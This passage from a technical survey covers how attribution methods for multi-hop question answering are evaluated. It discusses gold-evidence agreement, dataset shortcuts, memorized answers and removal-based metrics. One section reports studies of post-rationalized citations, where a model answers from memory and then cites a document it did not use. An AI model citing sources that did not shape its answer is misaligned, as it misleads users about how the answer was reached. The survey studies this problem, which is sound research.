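| Llama 70B | none | 87.6 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama 1B | synthetic questions | 89.6 | 69.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama 1B | HotpotQA's gold evidence | 87.5 | 79.9 | 83.5 |
| Llama 1B | gold evidence from HotpotQA and SQuAD, more samples | 87.0 | 85.2 | 86.1 |

On multi-hop questions, the untrained 70B model was usually right about the sentences it named but missed most of the others that people had marked. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about single passages, its precision and recall were both above 95%. One would expect this difference if the model often named the sentence containing the answer to a multi-hop question but left out the one leading to it.

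Some of the benefit of gold evidence may come from learning the annotators' habits. The 1B model trained only on HotpotQA had a precision of 41.3% on SQuAD, so it apparently selected too many sentences there. The same model trained only on SQuAD had a recall of just 20.0% on HotpotQA.

These trained models score much higher than CAMAB, though on a different selection of questions. But they select sentences without using the model that produced the answer, so they would select the same ones whether that model combined passages A and B or answered "Torne" from memory.

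### From token scores to passage scores

Gradient and attention methods score tokens, while annotators mark sentences or passages, so researchers have to combine the token scores before comparing them. The choice of method can change the ranking when passages differ in length. Here are hypothetical scores for four passages from the running example:

| Passage | Tokens | Sum | Average | Highest token |
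|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| B | 100 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| Long distractor | 200 | 0.60 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Short distractor | 10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.05 |

Summing the token scores in each passage selects the long distractor and passage B as the top two. Averaging them selects passage A and the short distractor. Both methods have an F1 of 0.5, but they find different supporting passages. Using each passage's highest token score selects A and B, although a single stray token could just as easily rank a distractor first.

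*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* averages token scores within each sentence, while *DeltaTrace* adds up the positive ones and ignores the negative ones. Ignoring negative scores can favour long passages. If half of the long distractor's tokens scored +0.006 and half scored −0.006, they would cancel out in an ordinary sum, but the positive scores alone would add up to 0.60. The limit of 30% of the text partly offsets this advantage, because a long sentence uses more of the allowance.

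*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of length in a related task, tracing a model's output to documents in its training data. The relevant documents competed with 12-token decoys about a tenth as long. Two methods had recalls of 0.05 and 0.18 when they averaged the token scores in each document, and 0.85 and 0.99 when they summed the same scores. Averaging only a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens in each document worked best in most tests.

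When a method's token scores add up to the total effect, summing them within each passage gives passage scores that also add up to it. But sums make it harder to compare the shares of passages of different lengths. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) summed token scores to measure how much credit went to the first of two supporting documents. The first document's share was often higher when the model answered the whole question correctly but failed a sub-question. Differences in length could contribute to such a result.

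Token scores also have to be combined across the response. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) notes that taking the maximum over response tokens picks up noise, while averaging lets linking words dilute the evidence for the words that matter. In *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025), switching to the maximum worsened results by 0.69% to 19.16%, and the effect of averaging depended on the dataset. Methods that remove whole sentences or passages don't need to combine scores across input tokens, because they score the same units that annotators marked.

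### What agreement with annotators shows

Because gold evidence reflects human judgement, the test measures plausibility, which is enough for some purposes. Once a dataset has its labels, anyone can repeat the test cheaply and get the same result. Good highlights may also help a reader check an answer. Radevski and colleagues had 12 people judge whether answers were correct, with and without highlighted evidence:

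| Highlights | Average time per answer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171.8 seconds | 84.1% |
| From the untrained 1B model | 163.4 seconds | 77.3% |
| From the 1B model trained on synthetic questions | 148.6 seconds | 86.4% |

The study had so few participants that the 2.3-point gain in accuracy with the better highlights is weak evidence that they help. The result does suggest that poor highlights can be worse than none.

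Agreement can also be indirect evidence of faithfulness, depending on how a method works. CAMAB doesn't use the gold labels and scores sentences only by their effect on the answering model. If that model ignored the marked sentences, it would be hard to explain why CAMAB ranked one of them first 78% of the time. This argument doesn't apply to a separate model trained to recognize supporting sentences, which would find them whether or not the answering model used them.

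Low agreement is harder to interpret because either the method or the model could be responsible. The hypothetical model from the previous section needs only passage A, and its correct scores are 0.8 for A and 0 for everything else. A method that reports only the passages with an effect finds one of the two marked passages, for a recall of 0.5, while a method that wrongly credits both has a recall of 1. This affects real evaluations because models sometimes answer without using the marked passages. Li and colleagues propose reporting that the model used no evidence when every score is close to zero. That report could be correct for an answer from memory, but its recall would be zero.

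Some work still treats agreement as a sign of faithfulness. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) compares its scores with the marked sentences in 989 HotpotQA examples, and concludes from these and other results that its approach makes faithful interpretability possible. It also reports the best-performing sampling setting for each range of input lengths, which tends to overstate how well the method would do on new questions.

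*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes the main objection to relying on agreement, which is that a document can support an answer without having produced it. A model might already know that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answer from memory, and then cite a document that supports the answer. The paper calls this post-rationalization. The reader would see the same citation if the model had used the document. The paper therefore defines a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also causally affected it.

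To look for post-rationalization, they tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite sources, on real questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with five retrieved documents per question. They took short statements for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents, and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

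Wallat and colleagues write in their abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This overstates their result, because the figure comes from documents they had altered, not from citations in ordinary use. A model might also mistake a relevant document with the answer appended for real support, so citing it could reflect poor judgement about evidence rather than an answer from memory. The researchers acknowledge that their test assumes the added text does not change how the model reaches its answer. The experiment is therefore suggestive, but the objection doesn't depend on its numbers.

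*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could identify which document would change its decision most if removed. When each document was removed in turn, the model's choice proved correct on only 26% of 200 questions.

A model can also get better at answering questions while getting worse at identifying the evidence. *Compiled Memory* (2026) used lessons from past HotpotQA questions to rewrite the instructions for GPT-4o. When the lessons covered only how to derive answers, F1 for the answers rose but F1 for the supporting sentences fell.

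One response is to keep the same kind of scoring but replace the annotators' labels. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compares the sources a model lists with the sources that influenced its answer. Leaving out an influential source is an omission, and listing one that had no influence is a false attribution. A model that always lists every source scores 0.50, and so does one that never lists any. Applying this method to multi-hop questions requires a way to measure influence when two passages matter only together.

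## Right answers reached without the marked passages

A model can sometimes answer a multi-hop question from just one of its supporting passages. In the running example, suppose that Torne is the only birthplace mentioned anywhere in the input. A model can then answer "Torne" from passage B without working out who composed *Velmara*. If passage B alone gives that answer a probability of 0.9, the model's behaviour becomes

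f(a, b) = 0.1 + 0.8b

Passage A now has no effect, so its correct score is zero under both leave-one-out and Shapley values. The dataset would still mark passage A as gold evidence, so a comparison with the annotations would count the zero as a missed hop.

### Single-passage models on HotpotQA

Researchers found shortcuts of this kind soon after HotpotQA came out. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that could not combine passages, because it used BERT, an early language model, to read the question with one passage at a time. For each passage, BERT produced an answer and a score for how likely the passage was to contain no answer. The system returned the answer from the passage with the lowest score. Its F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best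 multi-passage system in their comparison.

People could take the same shortcut. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students had an F1 of 87.4 with all ten passages. A different group had an F1 of 82.1 when they saw the eight distractors and the passage containing the answer, but not the other supporting passage.

To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needs in order to answer them:

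| What the question needs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both passages | 27% |
| One passage, because the distractors contain no other answer of the right kind | 35% |
| One passage, because part of the question is enough to identify the answer | 26% |
| One sentence, which contains everything | 8% |
| Unclear, because the annotated answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

The question about Corliss Archer and *Kiss and Tell*, which MaxShapley splits into two key points, belongs in the second row. Only one actress in the ten passages held a government position, so a reader can answer without using the film. Comparison questions were harder to answer with a shortcut. The single-passage model did little better than chance when a question clearly required comparing two things, such as which of two writers was born first.

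Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. In one example, the question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence with the answer describes "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", so it can be identified by the words it shares with the question. They caution that picking the right sentence is easier than answering, since a sentence can contain several plausible answers.

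Retraining undid most of the benefit of better distractors. When Min and colleagues replaced the distractors with passages that their single-passage model scored highly, its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it on distractors chosen the same way, its F1 rose to 60.1.

### Testing for disconnected reasoning

Restricted models show that shortcuts exist, but a model that reads all ten passages together might not use them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, designed a test that works on any model. They call reasoning disconnected if a model could reach its answer by looking at separate parts of the input, none of which contains all the supporting passages, and then simply picking between the results. For a question with two supporting passages, the test has four steps:

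1. Make two versions of the input, one without passage A and one without passage B.
2. Have the model answer each version separately and record its confidence.
3. Keep the more confident answer and score it against the correct one.
4. Compare this with the model's score on the full input, and credit the lower of the two to disconnected reasoning.

The test credits the rest of the model's original score to combining the passages. When there are three or more supporting passages, it tries every way of splitting them into two groups and uses the split with the highest score.

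In the shortcut version of the running example, the model answers "Torne" with probability 0.9 when passage A is missing. When passage B is missing, the input contains no birthplace, so the model will probably be less confident in its answer. The test keeps "Torne" and counts the answer as disconnected. In the original example, "Torne" has a probability of only 0.1 whichever passage is missing, so the model would usually fail the test's questions and get credit for combining the passages.

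XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored 71.9 answer F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after subtracting the score achievable through disconnected reasoning. A much simpler and less accurate model had about the same number of points left. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that most of the progress on HotpotQA had come from better shortcuts. To check their test, they trained a version of XLNet that could read only one passage at a time, and the test correctly measured nearly all of its score as disconnected reasoning.

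Identifying the supporting passages without connecting them was even easier. XLNet, trained on the incomplete inputs, had an F1 of 91.2 when the researchers merged the passages it selected from each version. This matters for attribution because high agreement with annotations is possible even when a model treats the two passages as unrelated.

However, the test only measures how a model behaves when a passage is missing. A model might combine passages A and B when it has both, but answer with the only available birthplace when it has just B. The test would classify its reasoning as disconnected, and passage A would get a leave-one-out score of zero, even though the model used A when it had both passages. The researchers also acknowledge that the test unfairly penalizes a model that has already learned the missing fact.

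### How MuSiQue made shortcuts harder

The problem gets worse with longer chains. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.8. Its chance of completing a four-step chain is at most 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If it can guess the last step half the time without the earlier ones, it will be right more often by skipping them. When Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue the following year, they aimed to make guessing less likely to succeed than working through the chain.

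The main step was the filter described earlier, which blanks out the bridge entity and discards questions that models can still answer. The researchers also drew the distractors from passages that answer other single-hop questions in their collection, so that each distractor looks as if it could support an answer. Finally, they kept the sub-questions, answers and supporting passages in the training set out of the test set, since a model could otherwise memorize them.

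The table gives answer F1 for restricted models on the three datasets, with the same number of training questions for each.

| What the model can use | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| The question and one passage | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

Without the filter, the single-passage score on MuSiQue would have been 59.2. With it, the best unrestricted model scored only 49.8, and a model could still get about three-quarters of that score through disconnected reasoning.

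A model trained to find the supporting passages without seeing the question had an F1 of 67.6 on HotpotQA, 92.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA and zero on MuSiQue. Supporting passages in the first two datasets evidently have features that distinguish them from distractors, perhaps because two of the supporting passages are about linked subjects. An attribution method that detected those features would agree well with the annotations without measuring anything about the answer.

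### Recent language models

Recent models often keep the right answer when they lose a piece of gold evidence. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They took the questions each model answered correctly, deleted the evidence for one hop at a time, and measured how often the answer became wrong, which they call the behavioural necessity rate. They deleted a whole supporting passage for MuSiQue and the marked sentences from one passage for the other two datasets.

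| Dataset | Accuracy on full input | Accuracy after deleting unrelated text | Behavioural necessity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 87.3% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 81.5% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 88.6% | 89.1% | 17.0% |

Single-passage shortcuts alone cannot explain rates this low. In the shortcut version of the running example, deleting passage B changes the answer and deleting passage A does not, so the rate is 50%. If every HotpotQA question has two deletions to test, a rate of 16.6% means that for at least two-thirds of the correctly answered questions, the answer stayed the same whichever passage was deleted. The models therefore often didn't need the passage that was supposed to contain the answer. They may have memorized the answer or found it elsewhere in the input. Some correct answers would also have been lucky guesses, especially on yes-or-no questions.

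As Tao and colleagues point out, the rate measures whether the model still gives the answer after the evidence is deleted, not whether it used that evidence when it was present. The rate also covers only questions that a model gets right, and a disproportionate number of those probably have shortcuts.

Experiments suggest that smaller models depend more on the text. In the study that found the weakest link effect, Zhang and colleagues also told models with 7 to 14 billion parameters which two documents contained the evidence. When both documents were in the last third of the input, this raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 percentage points. Without this help, the models evidently couldn't answer those extra questions from memory or by a shortcut. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns questions that strong models already answer correctly.

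### Answering from memory

A model can use memorized facts in place of one hop or the whole chain. A model that has memorized that Ilse Brandt composed *Velmara* needs only passage B, and one that has memorized where the composer of *Velmara* was born needs neither passage. The second model may not even have to retrieve the composer's name, since *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of multi-step reasoning, describes networks that store a direct link between the first and last entities in a chain.

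In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B already knew the bridge entity in each MuSiQue question by asking it the first sub-question without any passages. They then removed the passage for the first hop and asked the full question. The table shows accuracy on two-hop questions before and after the removal.

| How the model answers | First hop not known | First hop known |
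|---|---|---|
| Directly | 26.0% → 20.8% | 33.6% → 33.3% |
| After written reasoning | 40.3% → 14.8% | 40.2% → 30.0% |
| Directly, after training on MuSiQue | 63.9% → 36.2% | 57.5% → 52.2% |

When the model knew the first hop and answered directly, removing the passage made almost no difference on average, so a method that scored it near zero would usually be right. Removing the passage mattered far more when the model did not know the first hop and wrote out its reasoning.

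More surprisingly, the trained model still answered 36.2% of questions correctly when it had neither the first passage nor, apparently, any memory of its contents. It may have remembered some final answers, but training on MuSiQue probably also taught it to guess well from the remaining passages. So even if one model can't easily use shortcuts on a dataset, another may learn to.

A simple way to test whether a model can answer from memory is to ask the question without any passages. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini then gave exactly the right answer to 29.4% of HotpotQA questions, 23.1% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 13.1% of MuSiQue questions. GPT-5 answered 25.0% of MuSiQue questions correctly. It also often supplied bridge entities that no retrieved passage had named, which suggests that memory becomes a bigger problem as models improve.

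*NovelHopQA* (2025) adds a second control by replacing the relevant text with irrelevant text. This helps separate knowledge of the answer from any benefit of having something to read. But a model can fail both tests and still be able to answer one hop without its passage. If it can name the composer of *Velmara* but not her birthplace, it can't answer the full question without passages, but it doesn't need passage A. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) addresses this by removing each piece of evidence in turn and keeping a question only if the model then fails to answer correctly.

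The other approach is to invent the facts. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses questions about made-up documents and checks that a model cannot answer them when given only the question. *MemoReason* (2026) starts from real documents and replaces their names and numbers under rules that keep the facts consistent. Comparing a model's answers on the two versions shows how much familiarity with the real facts affects its reasoning. In a pilot for *MemGym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents remember documents they read earlier, agents scored between 0.70 and 0.85 even without memory of the documents. After the researchers replaced real names and numbers and fixed some other problems, the average fell to 0.113.

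Shortcuts within the text remain possible with invented names, as the running example shows. Tao and colleagues changed the names and the distractors separately in 73 MuSiQue questions. The necessity rate rose from 23.3% with the original questions to 57.9% with invented entities and rewritten evidence. They then added competing chains, in which similar facts lead to a different answer. In the running example, such a chain might name the composer of another opera and give her birthplace. Either of two kinds of competing chain raised the rate to 85–87%, and both together raised it to 91.3%.

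The first increase does not isolate the effect of memory, because the rewriting also split some facts into pieces that the model had to combine. But the further increase shows that, even with unfamiliar names, the model still answered many questions correctly after the marked passages were deleted, until the distractors offered a plausible alternative.

### When a model fails the first sub-question

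Another way to look for shortcuts is to ask the sub-questions separately. However, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* provides evidence that a model can fail a sub-question and still use the relevant passage to answer the full question. A model that can't say who composed *Velmara* may therefore still have depended on passage A for its correct answer.

In one experiment, Gemma-3-27B-Instruct answered two-hop questions using only the two supporting documents, which could be in different languages. The languages were English, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. When the question and documents were all in English, the model got the first sub-question wrong and the second right in 7% of the cases where its final answer was correct. When at least one document was in a different language from the question, the average was 12% for English questions and 33% for Chinese ones.

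For the English questions, they also computed removal scores one token at a time and added them up for each document. The first document, which identifies the bridge entity, had at least a third of the total. Its share was often higher when the model had failed the first sub-question than when it had answered both sub-questions correctly.

The paper's interpretation is that the model still uses the first document, through some internal process that sub-questions don't reveal. This is plausible, because a model might use the description of a person in one document to find the same person in the other without being able to name them when asked. But several features of the experiment could produce the same scores.

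To exclude memory and shortcuts, the researchers discarded any question that their models could answer with one or both documents missing. The first document was therefore necessary for nearly all of the remaining questions, at least in the original English. A substantial score for it confirms that the filter worked, but is weak evidence of how often models need the first document in ordinary use. The result also doesn't conflict with the single-passage experiments, because this study would have discarded their shortcut questions.

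The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence, because each document's share also depends on the other document's effect. Suppose the first document has an effect of 0.3 in both groups, while the second has an effect of 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The first document's share is then 33% in one group and 50% in the other, although the model relies on it equally in both. The failed group was also small. For each language combination, it probably contained no more than about 100 of the 803 two-hop questions.

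In some of the failures, the model may have named the right person but used a spelling that didn't match the expected answer, since names have several possible spellings in Arabic or Chinese. This would fit the high failure rates for those languages, but it is less likely to explain the 7% for English.

The researchers also inserted distractors between the two documents in the failed cases. Distractors on the same topic as the first document lowered F1 more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the model relied on the first document and confused it with similar text. But they ran this test only on failed cases, so they can't tell whether those cases differ from the rest.

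The study gives good reason not to treat a failed sub-question as proof that a model ignored a passage, so an attribution method that credits passage A after such a failure could well be correct. The study gives much less reason to think that the first document matters more in those cases.

### What a low agreement score can mean

Four kinds of behaviour can lead to the answer "Torne". The table shows the correct leave-one-out scores for each, and how many of the two marked passages score above zero.

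| How the model reaches "Torne" | Correct scores (A, B) | Marked passages credited |
|---|---|---|
| Combines passages A and B | 0.8, 0.8 | 2 |
| Picks the only birthplace in the input | 0, 0.8 | 1 |
| Remembers the composer and reads passage B | 0, 0.8 | 1 |
| Remembers the whole answer | 0, 0 | 0 |

Low agreement can therefore come from an attribution error, a shortcut, the model's memory, a wrong annotation, or another passage that states the same fact. The scores alone don't show which cause is responsible. For example, the second and third rows have identical scores but different causes.

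In the second row, a perfect method would rank passage B first and tie passage A with the eight distractors at zero. With ties broken at random, its expected average precision is 0.71, and its expected F1 for the top two passages is 0.56. A method that wrongly gave passages A and B 0.4 each would score 1 on both measures.

Comparing two methods on the same model and questions doesn't solve the problem, since the method that agrees more with the marked passages could be the one crediting a passage that had no effect on the answer. CAMAB found a second marked sentence in HotpotQA less reliably than a first, perhaps partly because the second sentence had no effect on the model's answer for some questions.

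A researcher could restrict the comparison to questions that the model answers correctly with both supporting passages but incorrectly when either one is removed. Low agreement on those questions would be much stronger evidence against a method. But few questions might remain, since at most about one in six correctly answered questions would qualify at the necessity rate that Tao and colleagues found for HotpotQA. The selection would also be valid only if deleting a passage is a fair test of whether the model needs it.

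## Removing passages and measuring the change

If a passage influenced an answer, deleting it should make that answer less likely. Removal tests check attribution scores by deleting or masking the parts of the input that scored highest, running the model again, and measuring how far the probability of the original answer falls. Unlike a comparison with gold evidence, these tests don't penalize a method for giving no credit to a gold passage that the model didn't need.

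### The main measures

As before, v(S) is the probability of the original answer when the input contains only the parts in S. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, introduced two measures for the k highest-scoring parts:

comprehensiveness = v(all) − v(all except the top k)

sufficiency = v(all) − v(only the top k)

A good attribution method has high comprehensiveness, because removing the parts it scores highest makes the answer worse. It also has a *low* sufficiency value, because keeping only those parts nearly restores the answer.

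In testing ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a version of comprehensiveness on the log scale:

top-k drop = log v(all) − log v(all except the top k)

A deletion curve avoids choosing k. *RISE* (2018) introduced it for image classifiers, and researchers now apply it to text. Delete the parts one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and let v_k be the probability after k deletions. Then rescale:

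r_k = (v_k − v(none)) / (v(all) − v(none))

The curve starts at 1 and ends at 0. A small area under it is good because it means the score for the answer dropped sharply early on. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and restores the parts in the same order, so a large area is good.

Both curves depend only on the order of the scores. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, prove that adding the same constant to every score leaves the RISE areas unchanged. A method could therefore give distractors almost as much credit as supporting passages without any penalty. Their alternative, magnitude aligned scoring (MAS), compares the deletion curve with m_k, the share of the total score that belongs to parts still in the input:

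MAS = area under r_k + |r_k − m_k|

A lower score is better for the deletion version. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies both measures to models that read images and text, and clips the curves to the range from 0 to 1.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random removals instead of an ordered list. For each removal, it adds up the scores of the parts that remain and treats the sum as a prediction. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. Because it uses only ranks, it gives the same result for probabilities, log-probabilities and log-odds.

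### A blind spot for the second passage

In the original running example, the model needs both passages, A and B. Suppose one method gives A and B 0.4 each and ranks the passages B, A, distractors. Another misses half of the evidence by giving B 0.8 and every other passage zero. It happens to put A last among the tied passages, so its ranking is B, distractors, A.

| Measure | Better if | B, A, distractors | B, distractors, A |
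|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top two | higher | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Top-two drop | higher | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Deletion area | lower | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| MAS, deletion | lower | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sufficiency, top two | lower | 0 | 0.8 |
| Insertion area | higher | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| LDS | higher | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Deleting B lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and later deletions don't change it, so the two deletion curves are identical. MAS does worse than the plain deletion area because it gives a better result to the scores that missed passage A. Its result is better when the scores are proportional to the drop in probability at each deletion, and here the entire drop comes at the first one.

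Sufficiency distinguishes the two rankings. The ranking that puts B and A first brings the probability back to 0.9 after two passages are restored. With the other ranking, it stays at 0.1 until A is restored tenth. The LDS also distinguishes them, since some random removals take out A and leave B. But no set of scores can reach an LDS above 0.82 here, because a sum of separate scores always gives a higher prediction for one supporting passage than for none.

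Deletion curves have this blind spot because the model needs both passages together. If each passage separately added 0.4 to the probability, it would fall to 0.1 at the second deletion under one ranking and at the tenth under the other. Deletion curves are therefore least informative on the kind of question that multi-hop datasets are meant to contain. A simple fix is to delete only the second-ranked passage, which lowers the probability by 0.8 if that passage is A and leaves it unchanged if it is a distractor.

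Pan and colleagues' results for their bandit method, CAMAB, with Llama-3.1-8B show the expected pattern. On HotpotQA, deleting the top-ranked sentence lowered the log-probability by 0.521, and deleting the top five lowered it by 0.717. On a news summarization dataset, the drops were 0.400 and 1.129. The next four sentences therefore added 38% to the drop on HotpotQA and 182% on the summaries. The smaller increase on HotpotQA would occur if the model needed both passages together, but also if it used a shortcut based on a single sentence. In either case, the top-five drop is weak evidence of whether a method found the second passage.

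Sufficiency has its own weaknesses. Keeping two passages out of ten changes the input far more than deleting two. It also removes distractors that may have been lowering the probability, which can then rise above its original value.

Scoring a response one sentence at a time can also hide the role of passage A. Suppose the model writes, "The composer of *Velmara* is Ilse Brandt. She was born in Torne." When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute scores for one sentence, they hold the earlier sentences fixed. Brandt's name is then already in the response, so the model no longer needs passage A to produce "Torne". In their example, a response states a person's birth year and then their age. The scores for the age might not identify any source, because the age follows from the previous sentence. In the *Velmara* example, passage A should still score highly for the first sentence, but a user who checks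 only the sentence with the answer would miss it.

### What to put in the gap

Deleting a passage removes its facts but also moves every later passage forward. Zhang and colleagues showed in experiments on MuSiQue that position affects accuracy, so deleting a distractor might change an answer just by moving passage A.

Deletion can also change what the remaining text means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John. This matters on HotpotQA because its passages come from Wikipedia and often refer to their subject by a pronoun. In another of their examples, Llama-3-70B answered that Steven Wilson had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The sentence with the release date scored 7.96, and the sentence about King Crimson, which refers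 to Wilson only as "He", scored 5.17. Their HotpotQA tests keep a document's title as long as any of its sentences remains. This helps the model work out who "He" is, but the title may still contain part of a deleted sentence's information.

Masking a passage, unlike deleting it, keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions. In its removal experiments, AT2 (Attribution with Attention; Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) leaves the text in place and stops the model from attending to the removed tokens in any layer. *DeltaTrace* replaces the removed tokens with end-of-sequence markers. But long runs of these markers don't occur in the middle of ordinary text, so a model may become less confident because the input is strange rather than because a fact is missing.

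This worry seems minor when whole passages are removed. Tao and colleagues found that deleting unrelated text barely changed accuracy on multi-hop questions, and models that work with search engines routinely receive varying sets of passages. But this evidence doesn't cover tests that remove much more of the input. ContextCite deletes each sentence with probability one half, and computing a deletion curve involves removing text until none is left.

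Another response is to fill the gap with natural text. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, do this with RoBERTa, a small model trained to fill in missing words. The method starts from random scores and repeats three steps:

1. Pick 30% of the input tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
2. Measure how far the probability of the model's next token falls.
3. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others, by an amount that depends on the fall.

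It stops when the original token stays among the model's top three predictions even after RoBERTa replaces the lowest-scoring 70% of the input.

Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. When they averaged results by task or by model, ReAGent beat seven other methods in 17 of 18 comparisons. However, the inputs averaged only 35 to 50 tokens, and none of the three tasks involved multi-hop questions.

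Their comparison also gives little support to the idea that natural replacements produce better scores. Comprehensiveness was higher with random words than with RoBERTa's predictions for all six models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, it was 8.17 with random words and 5.11 with RoBERTa, on a log scale where zero means no better than random scores. RoBERTa's clear advantage was speed. The method needed an average of 108 to 364 steps with RoBERTa, compared with more than 3,000 with random words.

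This comparison isn't decisive, because the test used unnatural inputs. Zhao and Shan measured comprehensiveness by randomly setting some of the numbers that represent each token to zero, with more zeros for tokens that had higher scores, and measuring how much the model's whole next-token distribution changed. No real text produces such inputs, so the test may favour methods that also rely on unnatural ones.

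Replacing a passage's words with natural text causes a different problem on multi-hop questions. If RoBERTa replaces "Torne" with another town's name, passage B states a false birthplace. The probability of "Torne" then falls partly because the edited passage supports the other town, so the drop doesn't measure only the effect of removing passage B.

The choice of what replaces the removed input can change which attribution method ranks highest. Walker and colleagues argue that a good measure should rank methods the same way whichever replacement is used, and cite evidence that RISE does not. They report that MAS is 1.6 times more stable in this respect, but they tested it on image classifiers.

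### Retraining on the damaged inputs

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the problem of strange inputs. It deletes the highest-scoring parts of every training example, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on examples with gaps, a fall in accuracy is more likely to come from missing information.

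Walker and colleagues set this approach aside because it needs a lot of data and a separate training run for each model. A more basic objection for multi-hop questions is that the retrained model may find a different way to answer. After training on MuSiQue, for example, Qwen2.5-7B got better at answering that dataset's questions without the first passage. Retraining without passage A could similarly teach a model to guess from passage B. Passage A would then seem to matter little under ROAR, even if the original model could not answer without it.

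### Judging removal methods by removal

Many attribution methods use the same kind of experiment that later evaluates them. Leave-one-out scores achieve the highest possible top-one drop by construction, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. ContextCite fits its formula to the effects of random removals, and the LDS measures how well that formula predicts such effects. AT2 also learns its coefficients from removals.

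An attribution method can go further and optimize its scores for the measures themselves. *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) does this for image models. Its method chooses first the order and then the size of the scores to do well on such measures, and it beat seven existing methods by an average of 12% across 12 measures. Such a result is not independent evidence that the scores describe the model's reasoning better.

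The usual defence is that influence means the effect of removal, so the evaluation is not circular because it checks how accurately a method estimates a well-defined quantity. Accuracy is a real question for ContextCite, which may run the model only 32 times on a HotpotQA input with an average of 42 sentences. If a question needs two particular sentences, both will be present in only about eight of those runs. If it needs four, all four will be present in about two. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few removals to check the scores before trusting them.

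The defence is sound, but it supports only the narrower claim that a method with a high LDS predicts the effects of one kind of removal. A researcher could get somewhat more independent evidence by fitting the scores with one kind of removal, such as masking, and testing them with another, such as deletion.

Methods based on changing the input don't necessarily score best on removal tests, either. *DeltaTrace* reports deletion areas for seven methods with Qwen3-8B, replacing deleted text with end-of-sequence markers. The table shows five of these methods. FlashTrace, an earlier method, follows importance through a response of many tokens, and the information flow routes method traces it through the network's internal connections.

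| Method | HotpotQA (48 questions) | MoreHopQA (95 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaTrace | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| FlashTrace | 0.033 | 0.128 |
| Information flow routes | 0.075 | 0.146 |
| Perturbation | 0.133 | 0.249 |
| ReAGent | 0.145 | 0.265 |

The two methods that score tokens by changing the input, perturbation and ReAGent, did much worse than the three that trace influence through the network. The test favored DeltaTrace because it computes its scores by dividing up the effect of end-of-sequence masking, while ReAGent relies on natural replacements. DeltaTrace's lead over FlashTrace on HotpotQA is small for a sample of 48 questions.

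The blind spot is probably less severe in this experiment than in the running example, because the test measured the probability of the full response, including the written reasoning. If the reasoning mentions the bridge entity, deleting the passage that identifies that entity should lower the probability further, even after the passage with the answer is gone.

### Results on HotpotQA

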